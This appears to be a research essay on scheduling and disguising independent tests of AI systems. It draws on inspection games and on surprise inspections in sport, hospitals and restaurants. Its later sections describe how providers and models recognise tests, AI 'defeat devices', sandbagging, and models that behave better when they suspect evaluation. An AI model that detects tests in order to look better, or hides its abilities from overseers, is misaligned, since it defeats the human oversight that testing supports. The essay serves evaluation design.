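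Random timing makes accidental changes harder to catch, because the runs sometimes bunch together. At two runs a month, there is a 14 per cent chance that a given 30-day period contains none. A tester who ran the battery every 15 days would catch a ten-day change 53 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for random runs. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that an inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time a violation goes undetected. Regular runs also do better by that measure, because they detect a lasting change after about 11 days on average, compared with 19 for random runs.

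A tester concerned only about accidents should therefore use a regular timetable. But a provider that knows the timetable, and can restore good behaviour for each test, cuts the 53 per cent chance of detection to zero. One compromise is to run the battery once in each half of the month, at a random hour, which catches the ten-day change about 50 per cent of the time. Unlike with fully random timing, though, a provider that notices the run knows it will not be tested again until the next half-month begins, about a week later on average.

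The tester can also divide a fixed number of requests into a few large runs or many small ones. Suppose the tester can send 1,000 requests a month, and a fault lowers the refusal rate from 95 to 80 per cent for ten days. A single run of 1,000 at a random time would catch the fault only about 28 per cent of the time, because it would usually miss those ten days. Ten random runs of 100 would catch it about 96 per cent of the time, if the tester flags any run whose number of refusals differs from the baseline run's by at least seven. At a false alarm rate of 4 per cent per run, the tester would get one about every two and a half months, and so should repeat a flagged run before reporting a change. Small runs often miss small changes, but a cumulative sum can combine their results if the change lasts.

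### Why an inspector randomises

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following rules it could gain by breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications in arms control, accounting and environmental monitoring.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport to explain why both sides randomise. Imagine a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 for each check. If inspectors check everybody, everybody pays and the checks are wasted. If inspectors therefore stop checking, passengers stop paying and it becomes worthwhile to check again. The only stable outcome is one in which both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour:

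$$\text{share checked}=\frac{\text{fare}}{\text{fine}}=5\%,\qquad \text{share not paying}=\frac{\text{cost of a check}}{\text{fine}}=2.5\%$$

If inspectors check 5 per cent of trips, a passenger who never pays the fare pays an average of €3 a trip in fines, which is the same as the fare. Doubling the fine would halve the check rate needed to make the two equal.

In this model the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the city's figures roughly matched the recommended check rate, and he suggests that the checks were not truly random. People who regularly travelled without a ticket often recognised the inspectors before a check. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in when and how often people travelled.

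The same reasoning gives a condition for deterrence. If a violation brings a gain *G* when nobody detects it and a loss *L* when somebody does, it stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection satisfies

$$P>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

To deter a ten-day violation when the penalty equals the gain, the tester needs a detection probability above 50 per cent. This takes about 2.6 random runs a month if each has a 0.8 chance of detecting the violation. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a detection probability of 10 per cent is enough, which takes one run every eleven weeks. If there is no penalty, only certain detection would deter the violation. Many outside testers of AI systems are close to this case, because their main sanction is bad publicity.

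An inspector can benefit from announcing the rule for choosing inspections while keeping the dates secret. Avenhaus calls this inspector leadership, and it works only if the inspected party believes the inspector will follow the rule. In his model with false alarms, an inspected state always has some reason to cheat if both sides choose at the same time. If the inspector first commits to a suitable testing procedure, the state's best response is to comply.

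### Inspections that the other side can count

Keeping inspection dates secret is less useful if the inspected party can see when an inspection has happened. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with only a few inspections to spread over a longer period. The inspected party sees each one and can wait until the inspector has none left.

With a single inspection remaining, von Stengel's solution is to use it in the current period with a probability of

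$$\frac{1}{n+b}$$

where *n* is the number of periods left and *b* is the penalty as a multiple of the reward for cheating. With four weeks and a penalty equal to the reward, the inspector should inspect in the first week with a probability of one fifth. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to one quarter in the second week, one third in the third and certainty in the fourth. A party that plans one violation can still expect to gain 60 per cent of the reward on average, because it may be able to cheat after the inspection.

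An inspector who could conceal the inspection would do best to give each week an equal chance, and the expected gain would fall to 50 per cent. Concealment matters much more when the penalty is larger. If the penalty is four times the reward, a party that sees the inspection still expects to gain 37.5 per cent of the reward. If it cannot see the inspection, it expects to lose 25 per cent and would do better to follow the rules.

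A tester with a fixed number of runs a month faces the same problem if the provider can recognise the runs. The tester can reduce it by keeping some runs in reserve, or by choosing the times at random so that a run today does not make one tomorrow less likely. Publishing results immediately also reveals when a run took place.

Random timing matters less when a violation leaves lasting traces. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, model nuclear facilities in the European Union, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart, Euratom, look for illegal activity. In the model, the inspectors make two unannounced visits during the year and check the inventory thoroughly at the end. An operator who breaks the rules wants to go undetected for as long as possible.

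If a visit never misses a violation and never causes a false alarm, the best times for the two visits are after four and eight months, and the operator will follow the rules if the penalty outweighs the benefit of going undetected for a third of a year. If each visit misses half of all violations, the best times are after three and six months, and the operator will follow the rules if the penalty outweighs the benefit of going undetected for half a year. Avenhaus and Krieger advise planners to ignore false alarms when choosing dates, because they change the dates so little.

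The operator could work out these dates in advance but would gain nothing from knowing them, because in the inspection model an illegal activity continues until an inspector finds it. This fits a case where someone has taken nuclear material and cannot put it back. An AI provider, however, can change its model for a week and restore it before the next test, leaving no trace in later answers. Evenly spaced tests are therefore much riskier for AI systems than for an inventory of nuclear material.

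### Surprise tests in sport

Anti-doping organisations test athletes at competitions and, without warning, at other times. According to Equey and colleagues, leading athletes belong to a registered testing pool and must report their whereabouts so that testers can find them. Athletes know the date of a competition and can prepare for it, so one might expect surprise tests between competitions to catch more athletes who dope.

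For EPO and related drugs, however, 0.21 per cent of analyses at competitions from 2016 to 2023 were positive, compared with 0.08 per cent at other times. Competitions accounted for 41 per cent of the analyses but 63 per cent of the positive results. This is weak evidence against surprise testing because the two kinds of test reach different athletes. Organisations usually test athletes first at competitions, where testing is cheaper, and add them to the pool for testing at other times as they reach a higher level. Equey and colleagues suggest that athletes who test positive at a competition have mismanaged their doping, underestimated the risk or know little about testing.

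Among tests outside competition, the rate of positive results fell from 0.21 per cent on an athlete's first such test to 0.09 per cent on the second. The surprise visits may have deterred some athletes from doping, or athletes may have learned to use smaller doses at times when they were less likely to be caught.

The time of day is also fairly predictable. Only 2.2 per cent of the analyses for these drugs came from tests between midnight and 6 a.m., and they produced 12 positive results. In eight of them, testers had notified the athlete in the evening and the session ran past midnight. Testers collected the other four samples between 5 and 6 a.m. An athlete may not know the day of the next test but can be fairly confident that nobody will come at 2 a.m. This is a serious gap if, as some experts believe, a small dose of EPO late in the evening can be undetectable by morning.

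The gap between the anonymous survey (43.6 per cent) and the official tests (0.5 per cent) at the 2011 World Championships suggests that tests also miss most doping. If both figures are right, the tests caught roughly one in 90 of the athletes who had doped in the past year. At that rate, an athlete who doped would need about 60 independent tests to have an even chance of being caught. The comparison is rough because many of these athletes had probably stopped doping before the championships, as one would expect when everyone knows the date.

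### Hospitals and nursing homes

The best-designed experiment on giving notice comes from health care. In many countries, outside surveyors visit hospitals to check whether they meet accreditation standards. Hospitals usually know the date 6 to 12 months ahead, and critics say this lets them look better than usual during the visit. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones.

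The researchers gave each of the 23 hospitals the date of a meeting between the surveyors and its management, and all of them expected to be inspected just before that meeting. The surveyors visited the 11 hospitals in the announced group when expected, but arrived at the other 12 about three months earlier. Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators in each department they selected.

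Giving notice made little difference. The hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0 per cent of measurements on unannounced visits and 96.5 per cent on announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better for unannounced visits. There was also no significant difference on the standards most important for patient safety.

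The trial was less precise than one would expect from 16,202 measurements. Ehlers and colleagues had planned for a correlation of 0.01 between measurements from the same hospital, but it was 0.11. By the formula used earlier for repeated prompts, the measurements gave only about as much precision as 200 independent ones. The trial is strong evidence against the doubling of failures that the researchers had expected, from 5 to 10 per cent. But it is compatible with a rise from 3.5 to 6 per cent, which would still be important.

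A greater limitation is that hospitals in the announced group had no formal reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed not to publish individual hospitals' results or use them for accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some managers may have done nothing, although they found no evidence of an agreement not to prepare. The trial therefore shows that notice made little difference when the results had few consequences for hospitals. It is much weaker evidence about inspections that can lead to a hospital losing its accreditation.

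Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, found only three relevant earlier studies. They also had inspectors visit Dutch nursing homes unannounced and then again with notice. The surprise visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, even though homes had time to correct problems before the second visit, which could have favoured the surprise visits. The surprise visits did give inspectors a better picture of the care that residents received. Announced visits were better for assessing the organisation and whether it had what it needed to provide good care.

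*Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian trial that gave 20 health care organisations and seven general practices two days' notice instead of the usual four months or a year. Overall ratings were similar to those from each participant's previous survey, but more organisations failed to reach the accreditation threshold. Ratings fell mainly on clinical standards and changed little on administration. The trial was small, the researchers did not assign the notice period at random, and other things may also have changed since the previous survey.

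Hinchcliff and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to show whether short-notice assessment works better. Australia has since made it mandatory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, a protocol for a study of how such assessment affects hospital culture.

A study of deaths in US hospitals gives the clearest sign that staff behave differently while inspectors are present. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals there, has visited unannounced since 2006. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared 244,787 patients admitted during an inspection week with 1,462,339 admitted in the three weeks before or after.

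Of patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths. In major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points. When they randomly reassigned the inspection dates 1,000 times, the observed fall was larger than 99.5 per cent of the resulting changes.

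The effect is small, and its cause is unclear. Infections and other safety measures did not differ significantly, so the data do not show what staff did differently. If the result is real, the hospitals improved soon after inspectors arrived and fell back after they left. They would therefore not have been at their best all the time, even though an inspection could come in any week. Even an unannounced inspector can thus measure unusual behaviour after arriving.

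### Restaurants and childcare centres

*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) estimates the effect of surprise on restaurant hygiene inspections in Los Angeles County, where the results matter to the business. Inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations, and 16.3 per cent more of the most serious kind, when a restaurant could not anticipate the visit. These are relative increases, so inspectors who would have found 100 serious violations on anticipated visits would find about 116 on surprise visits. The estimate comes from existing records, not an experiment, so it depends on how well Makofske separated surprise from other differences between inspections.

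Who carries out the inspection may matter even more. Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that Florida inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 27 per cent more violations than inspectors who had been there before. The researchers ruled out the possibility that regulators had become too close to the businesses. They attribute the gap to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cares about and to inspectors paying closer attention on their first visit. An AI provider that has seen the same tests many times could likewise improve only on what those tests measure, so it helps to have several testers who design their tests independently.

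A US study of childcare centres, described by Hinchcliff and colleagues, suggests that unannounced visits are most useful for finding poor performers. Inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of centres that had received an announced visit in the previous six months. Good centres did about as well as before, but poor ones did even worse. Chance alone would normally have improved the poor centres' results, because centres with unusually bad results tend to do better the next time. It is therefore plausible that the poor centres had prepared for the announced visit.

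### Why surprise matters in some places and not in others

Surprise seems to matter most when the inspected party can change its behaviour quickly. Kitchen staff can clean worktops the evening before a visit, and a nurse can follow a checklist more carefully while someone is watching, but building a working complaints system in a few days is much harder. This may be why the Dutch and Australian studies found that surprise helped inspectors observe care but not assess the organisation.

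Surprise also has no effect if the people being inspected find out first. Munich's regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors, and Hinchcliff and colleagues warn that someone may tip off an organisation before an unannounced visit. Advance knowledge can also be partial, as when athletes know that testers rarely come at night. In the Danish trial, the hospitals in the unannounced group did not know when the surveyors would come, so leaks probably do not explain the trial's result.

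Finally, the result must have consequences. Without them, the inspected party has little reason to prepare, and announced and unannounced inspections should produce similar results. The Danish hospitals faced no consequences, whereas restaurants in Los Angeles could be punished for violations.

These conditions fit the pattern of results, but no study has varied them separately. The studies also differ in country, measures and quality, so the explanation is tentative.

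### What this means for AI providers

AI providers can change their behaviour faster than any of the organisations in these studies. xAI altered Grok's answers by editing its system prompt, and OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. The two days' notice in the Australian trial would give an AI provider plenty of time to restore an older model, loosen or tighten a filter, and allocate more computing power. The provider could also easily reverse such changes after the test.

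A provider that can recognise a test may not need advance notice to respond to it differently, because its router can treat a single request differently as it arrives. Keeping the date secret protects only against preparations that take hours or days, so an unannounced test also needs to look like ordinary use.

Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, recommend repeating adversarial audits of AI agents at unpredictable times after release. They base this on the history of malicious software, which often behaves harmlessly when it detects that an analyst is watching. They claim only that an agent with tools can look for signs of a test, not that AI agents are malicious. Their recommendation is sensible, but it rests on an analogy, and they report no experiment on when or how often to repeat an audit.

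A provider can also learn roughly when to expect a test if the tester asks for a higher request limit, applies for trusted access or arranges a visit to the company's offices. Regulators give similar warning when they use their formal powers under the EU's AI Act. A small, continuous stream of requests from long-established accounts reveals less than a burst from a new account.

A bad result still has limited consequences. An outside tester can publish it, but no provider has to withdraw a model because of an independent test. Providers would have a much stronger motive to prepare for tests that could lead to a fine from the European Commission. If announced and unannounced tests agree today, that may only mean that the results have few consequences, as in Denmark. The two kinds of test could stop agreeing once regulators or large customers act on the results.

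The cases known so far also suggest that unannounced testing has modest benefits. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 were mostly mistakes or misjudged updates, and none of the companies' accounts describes an attempt to deceive testers. Deception would be less likely to become public, so its absence from these accounts does not show that it is rare. But a tester who spent the whole budget on making tests unpredictable would catch fewer ordinary faults than one who also tested regularly.

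Some tests are better with notice. An evaluator who wants to read deployment logs, interview engineers or run an internal version of the model needs the company's help. The nursing-home results also support announced visits for examining an organisation. The evaluator can compare what the company reports on such a visit with the results of the preceding months' surprise tests, which the company can no longer change.

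### A working schedule

A practical schedule combines regular cheap checks with full batteries at random times, and adds runs after releases and alarms.

| Test | When | What it is for | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check for any change | Every hour | Accidents and lasting changes | It could guess the timetable |
| Full battery | Random hours, two a month on average | Ordinary behaviour, changes that cheap checks miss, special treatment | The rule, but not the dates |
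| Full battery after an alarm | As soon as a second cheap check confirms the alarm | What has changed, and by how much | Nothing, unless it recognises the probes |
| Full battery after a release | The same day, then random hours at a higher rate for two weeks | A baseline that is harder to manipulate | That testers are likely to test on the first day |
| Review with the company's help | Once or twice a year | Records, explanations and internal versions | The date |

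The hourly check can run on a regular schedule because it is mainly meant to catch accidents, and the cheapest methods cost only a few dollars a year. If these checks caught half of all ten-day changes and the random batteries caught 41 per cent of the rest, the tester would catch about 71 per cent in total. The random batteries are especially important for changes the cheap checks cannot detect, such as a stricter safety classifier.

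The simplest way to choose random times is to have a script decide at random every hour whether to run the test. If the chance of a run is 1 in 360 each hour, the test will run twice in 30 days on average. The script should include nights, weekends and public holidays, or the schedule will have the same gap as the doping tests. About one interval in twenty between runs will be longer than 45 days. A tester who cannot accept such long intervals can require at least one run in each calendar month, but should keep the hourly random choice going after that run so that another remains possible that month.

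After a release, the tester can raise the hourly chance of a run to 1 in 72, which gives one run every three days on average. Two weeks will then include four or five runs on average, with a less than 1 per cent chance of none. A provider can easily make sure a new model is at its best on the first day, when testers and journalists are trying it. If the score falls in the random runs that follow, the first day's result was a poor baseline, whatever caused the drop.

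The effect of inspectors on US hospitals is also a reason to look for changes within a run. The tester can put the prompts in random order, send them over several hours and compare the first half with the second. A clear improvement halfway through could mean that the provider recognised the test and changed how it treated the account. It could also mean that a fault ended, so the tester should repeat the run from a different account.

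The tester should keep the lottery runs separate from those that follow an alarm or release. Lottery runs are a fair sample of the whole year, so the share that find a fault estimates how much of the time the system was faulty. If 3 of 24 find one, the best estimate is 12.5 per cent of the time, although the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 32 per cent. Including runs triggered by alarms would raise this estimate, because they happen when something already seems wrong.

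A provider might suspect that the tester chose the dates to make it look bad. The tester can guard against this by drawing the dates for the next few months in advance, adding a long random password to the list and publishing a hash of the result. Nobody can work out the dates from the hash, but when the tester later publishes the list and the password, anyone can check that they match. The tester can therefore announce the rule for choosing dates and later prove that the runs followed it, without giving the provider useful warning.

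## Keeping the test from being recognised

If the provider's software or the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, the tester learns only how the system behaves in tests, even if the test date is unpredictable.

Repeating a test adds little if the model can recognise it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests without writing insecure code. Suppose that, before testing, there was a 50 per cent chance that the assistant was misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1 per cent of the time. After 1,000 clean results, the probability that it is misaligned is less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could recognise every test and behave well in it, the probability would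 still be 50 per cent. If it could recognise 900 of the tests, only the other 100 would count as evidence, and the probability would fall to 27 per cent.

The provider can recognise a test from the account, payment details, timing and text. The model normally has only the text and any tools it can use, so one may recognise a test when the other does not.

### When the provider recognises the test

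In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests. Regulators test cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) explains that such software typically looks for patterns of steering and timing characteristic of the rollers. When Volkswagen's software detected a test, it adjusted the engine to pollute far less than it did on the road.

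Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring emissions on the road, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation. Comparing the same cars in the laboratory and on the road was enough to show that something was wrong, so they did not have to find or understand the software. Regulators have since adopted this method.

Kovařík and colleagues mention similar cases with other products. Some smartphones run faster when they detect a common benchmark. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later software update. HP had programmed the update to take effect only after several months, so a test on the day of purchase would not have caught the change.

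The best-known AI case is simpler, because no software had to detect the test. Meta knew which model it was sending. In April 2025, it submitted "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, which ranks models by the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena. The model briefly ranked second, but the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released was a different model. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that visitors had voted on, and tightened its rules. A tester can avoid this problem by obtaining the model the way a customer does.

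### A defeat device without a designer

Vehicle law calls software like Volkswagen's a defeat device. Ferrara applies the term to an AI system if it meets three conditions:

$$P_{\text{eval}}(\pi)\neq P_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

$$M(\cdot\mid\pi=1)\neq M(\cdot\mid\pi=0)$$

$$E_{\text{eval}}[\varphi]-E_{\text{deploy}}[\varphi]\geq\Delta>0$$

*π* is a property of the input, *M* is the system's output and *φ* is the score on the test's stated criterion. The first condition requires *π* to be a discriminator, meaning that it is either more common or less common in tests than in ordinary use. The second requires that the system behaves differently when *π* is present and that neither the system nor its operator has declared this. The third requires the difference to favour the system in tests by at least some amount *Δ*.

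Suppose 90 per cent of test prompts are multiple-choice questions, compared with 2 per cent of real requests. If a system refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests in that format and 85 per cent of the others, it will refuse about 97 per cent in tests and 85 per cent in use, a favourable gap of over 11 points. OpenAI's routing of suspicious cyber requests to a less capable model would not qualify, because OpenAI describes it publicly. A model that merely does worse on unfamiliar questions would not qualify either.

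The definition does not require intent. Ferrara collected 30 documented cases and classes 19 of them as having emerged in training, without anyone adding a mechanism on purpose. He also includes models that score well because their training data happened to contain the test questions.

This makes sense for measurement, since an outsider can observe a gap but not a motive, and the gap misleads the public either way. But "device" and "concealed" suggest that somebody built something and hid it. A model that has memorised the answers to an old test has no separate mode for being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. Ferrara chose the term partly because it implies a violation, which is a good reason to use it sparingly. A tester who finds a gap can report it as a gap, and call it a defeat device only with evidence that somebody designed it.

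### Varying one cue at a time

Ferrara proposes to look for such gaps by keeping the task the same and changing one of five kinds of cue at a time. The examples and alternatives in this table are illustrations.

| Kind of cue | Example in a test | Alternative | Who could react to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the prompt | Multiple-choice options | The same question in a user's loose wording | Provider or model |
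| Data sent with the request | A known research account | An ordinary account | Mainly the provider |
| Apparent identity of the user | Someone who writes like a safety researcher | A customer with an everyday reason to ask | Provider or model |
| Pattern of the whole set | Published questions on one subject | Unpublished questions on mixed subjects | The provider, or a model trained on the questions |
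| Signs of oversight | A remark that graders will read the answer | The same request without the remark | Mainly the model |

The test gives five differences in refusal rate, one for each cue removed. Suppose a system refuses 95 per cent of 400 harmful requests that contain all five cues. Removing any one of the first four leaves the rate between 94 and 96 per cent, but removing the signs of oversight lowers it to 86 per cent. That fall is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the tester knows which cue to examine next. Because each of the five comparisons could produce a false alarm, the tester should set the false-alarm rate for each at about 1 per cent.

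The method works through a public API, but Ferrara presents it as a research proposal and reports no trial of it. It can also miss cues when a test contains several. If the exam format and the known account are each enough to reveal the test, removing only one won't change the model's behaviour. The tester should therefore also run a version with all the cues removed.

Testers can vary the account and the text separately to help identify whether the model or the provider is causing a change in the answers. If the same text gets better answers through a known research account, the model is unlikely to be the cause, because it normally has no information about the account. If different wording changes the answers within one account, the cause could be the model or a filter the provider applies to the text.

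### Ordinary prompts and a local copy

A provider can recognise a test by its repeated questions, even if the tester uses an ordinary account and sends them at irregular times. Many cheap checks have this weakness. For example, a provider could easily recognise an hourly request consisting of the letter "x".

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, offer a less conspicuous check for models with published weights. They consider a host that secretly sends some requests to a compressed or altered version of the model, and that might use the genuine one whenever it notices a test. Their test sends each prompt to the host only once and does all the repetition on the tester's own machine:

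1. The tester collects 100 prompts of the kind that real users write. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
2. The tester sends each prompt to the host once and saves the answer, which is at most 30 tokens long.
3. An authentic copy of the model, running locally with the same settings, answers each prompt 100 times.
4. The tester scores every answer. For each token in it, the local model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks. An answer made up only of top-ranked tokens scores 0.
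5. For each prompt, the tester finds the position of the host's answer among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 70 of them, its position is 0.70. A random draw settles ties.
6. The tester checks whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the host serves the authentic model, its answer is like one more local answer and is equally likely to land anywhere. An altered model tends to choose tokens that the authentic one considers less likely, so too many positions are high. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the positions are:

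$$\omega^2=\frac{1}{12n}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2$$

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the positions for the *n* prompts, sorted from lowest to highest. Four evenly spaced positions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the minimum of 0.02, while positions of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38. With only four prompts, an honest host would produce a value that high between 5 and 10 per cent of the time, so the test uses 100 prompts.

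Zhu and colleagues measured the rank-based test's power as they varied the share of requests answered by an altered model from none to all, then averaged the results. A test that detected nothing would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate. For three models compressed to 4 bits, the rank-based test scored from 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for Model Equality Testing with the same number of requests. For hidden system prompts that loosened a model's restrictions, the rank-based test scored at least 0.86. It failed to detect 8-bit compression in two of the three models.

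Among commercial hosts, the rank-based test found clear differences in a Llama model at Nebius and Novita. Model Equality Testing also flagged a Mistral model at Hugging Face, but only because the host left out a space at the start of each answer. The rank-based test did not raise this false alarm.

The method requires an authentic local copy of the model, so it can't be used to test Claude and GPT models, whose weights are not public. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could look for prompts from WildChat, which anyone can download, or notice a series of requests that limit answers to 30 tokens. Using private prompts and varying the length limit would make the test harder to recognise.

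### How well models recognise tests

A model can still recognise a test that has been hidden from its provider. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an early systematic measurement of this ability, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's design. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to classify them. The team used five questions, chosen for how well they worked with GPT-4.1.

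The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83 per cent of the time. The highest AUC for transcripts of AI agents at work was 0.95.

Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 newer transcripts and chose the best questions for each model. Their 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored higher than its predecessors. The two studies used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not measure progress. Li and colleagues also found that 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed depended on which model had written the answers, an irrelevant feature that could distort comparisons.

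Tests can be much easier to recognise in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each type of conventional test, and wrongly flagged 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. Most of its judgments seemed to be based on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

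These mistakes about real users would not help a tester much. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, the model would wrongly flag about 54 real conversations for every test it caught. But if it behaved better whenever it suspected a test, it would still behave better in nearly every test.

All these studies asked the model directly. Li and colleagues treat the answers as an upper limit on how often it recognises tests unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. They assume that the model answers honestly. Asking afterwards also does not show whether the model had recognised the test while it was answering, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out.

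Researchers also count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning without being asked. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises tests, since it may recognise one and not mention it. The count can fall even as recognition rises, so a tester who relied on it alone could wrongly conclude that the problem was shrinking. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

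Reports on later models are no easier to interpret. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found this model mentioned tests more often than other recent ones, that an automated audit suggested the opposite, and that Anthropic believed the audit was wrong. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and asking readers to consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

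Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for signs that it recognises a test without asking it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The classifier separated tests from real use with an AUC of 0.82. It labelled 37, 81, 94 and 100 per cent of the prompts in four sets of deception tests as test-like. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar internal distinction in all six models it examined. Finding such a distinction inside a model does not prove that the model uses it.

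### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues, which found that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently. A model may therefore recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested and observe how it behaves. Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. It reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects on other tests (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that an earlier experiment of this kind made Claude Sonnet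 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the result with Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it does not suspect a test. Or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse. In that case it would be equally suspicious of a real criminal, and suppressing the suspicion would make the model look worse than it is in ordinary use.

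*Value Leakage* (2026) used a simpler intervention, adding a sentence before each prompt to say that it was part of an evaluation. Measured bias fell in almost all the models shown, so being told about a test can change how a model behaves. The result also suggests that the models had not already been acting as if they were being tested, because then the sentence should have made no difference.

Other results suggest that awareness of being tested has only small effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who edited the reasoning of open-weight models to add or remove remarks about being tested. The models' answers changed little, if at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues on whether models complied with requests more often when they believed they were being watched.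 The difference exceeded 1 per cent in only five of 25 models.

These findings are compatible, because removing a remark from the written reasoning may leave the model's internal recognition intact, while Anthropic's method acts on the internal activity directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal awareness of being tested altered its compliance with harmful requests. The effect of recognition seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so testers cannot apply one standard correction for it.

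*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Deliberate concealment may be even harder to deal with than test recognition. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained models, some of which hid abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five after receiving more powerful tools. Tossing a coin would give 2.5 correct on average. The experiment involved one small team and models trained to be difficult, so it does not show how often ordinary models hide their abilities.

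### Disguised probes

A disguised probe should avoid the cues that models use to recognise tests. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Needham's team found that these include testing vocabulary, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges. Real users make typing errors, leave out information and ask follow-up questions. A probe about a dangerous mixture of cleaning products could therefore come up partway through a conversation about cleaning a bathroom.

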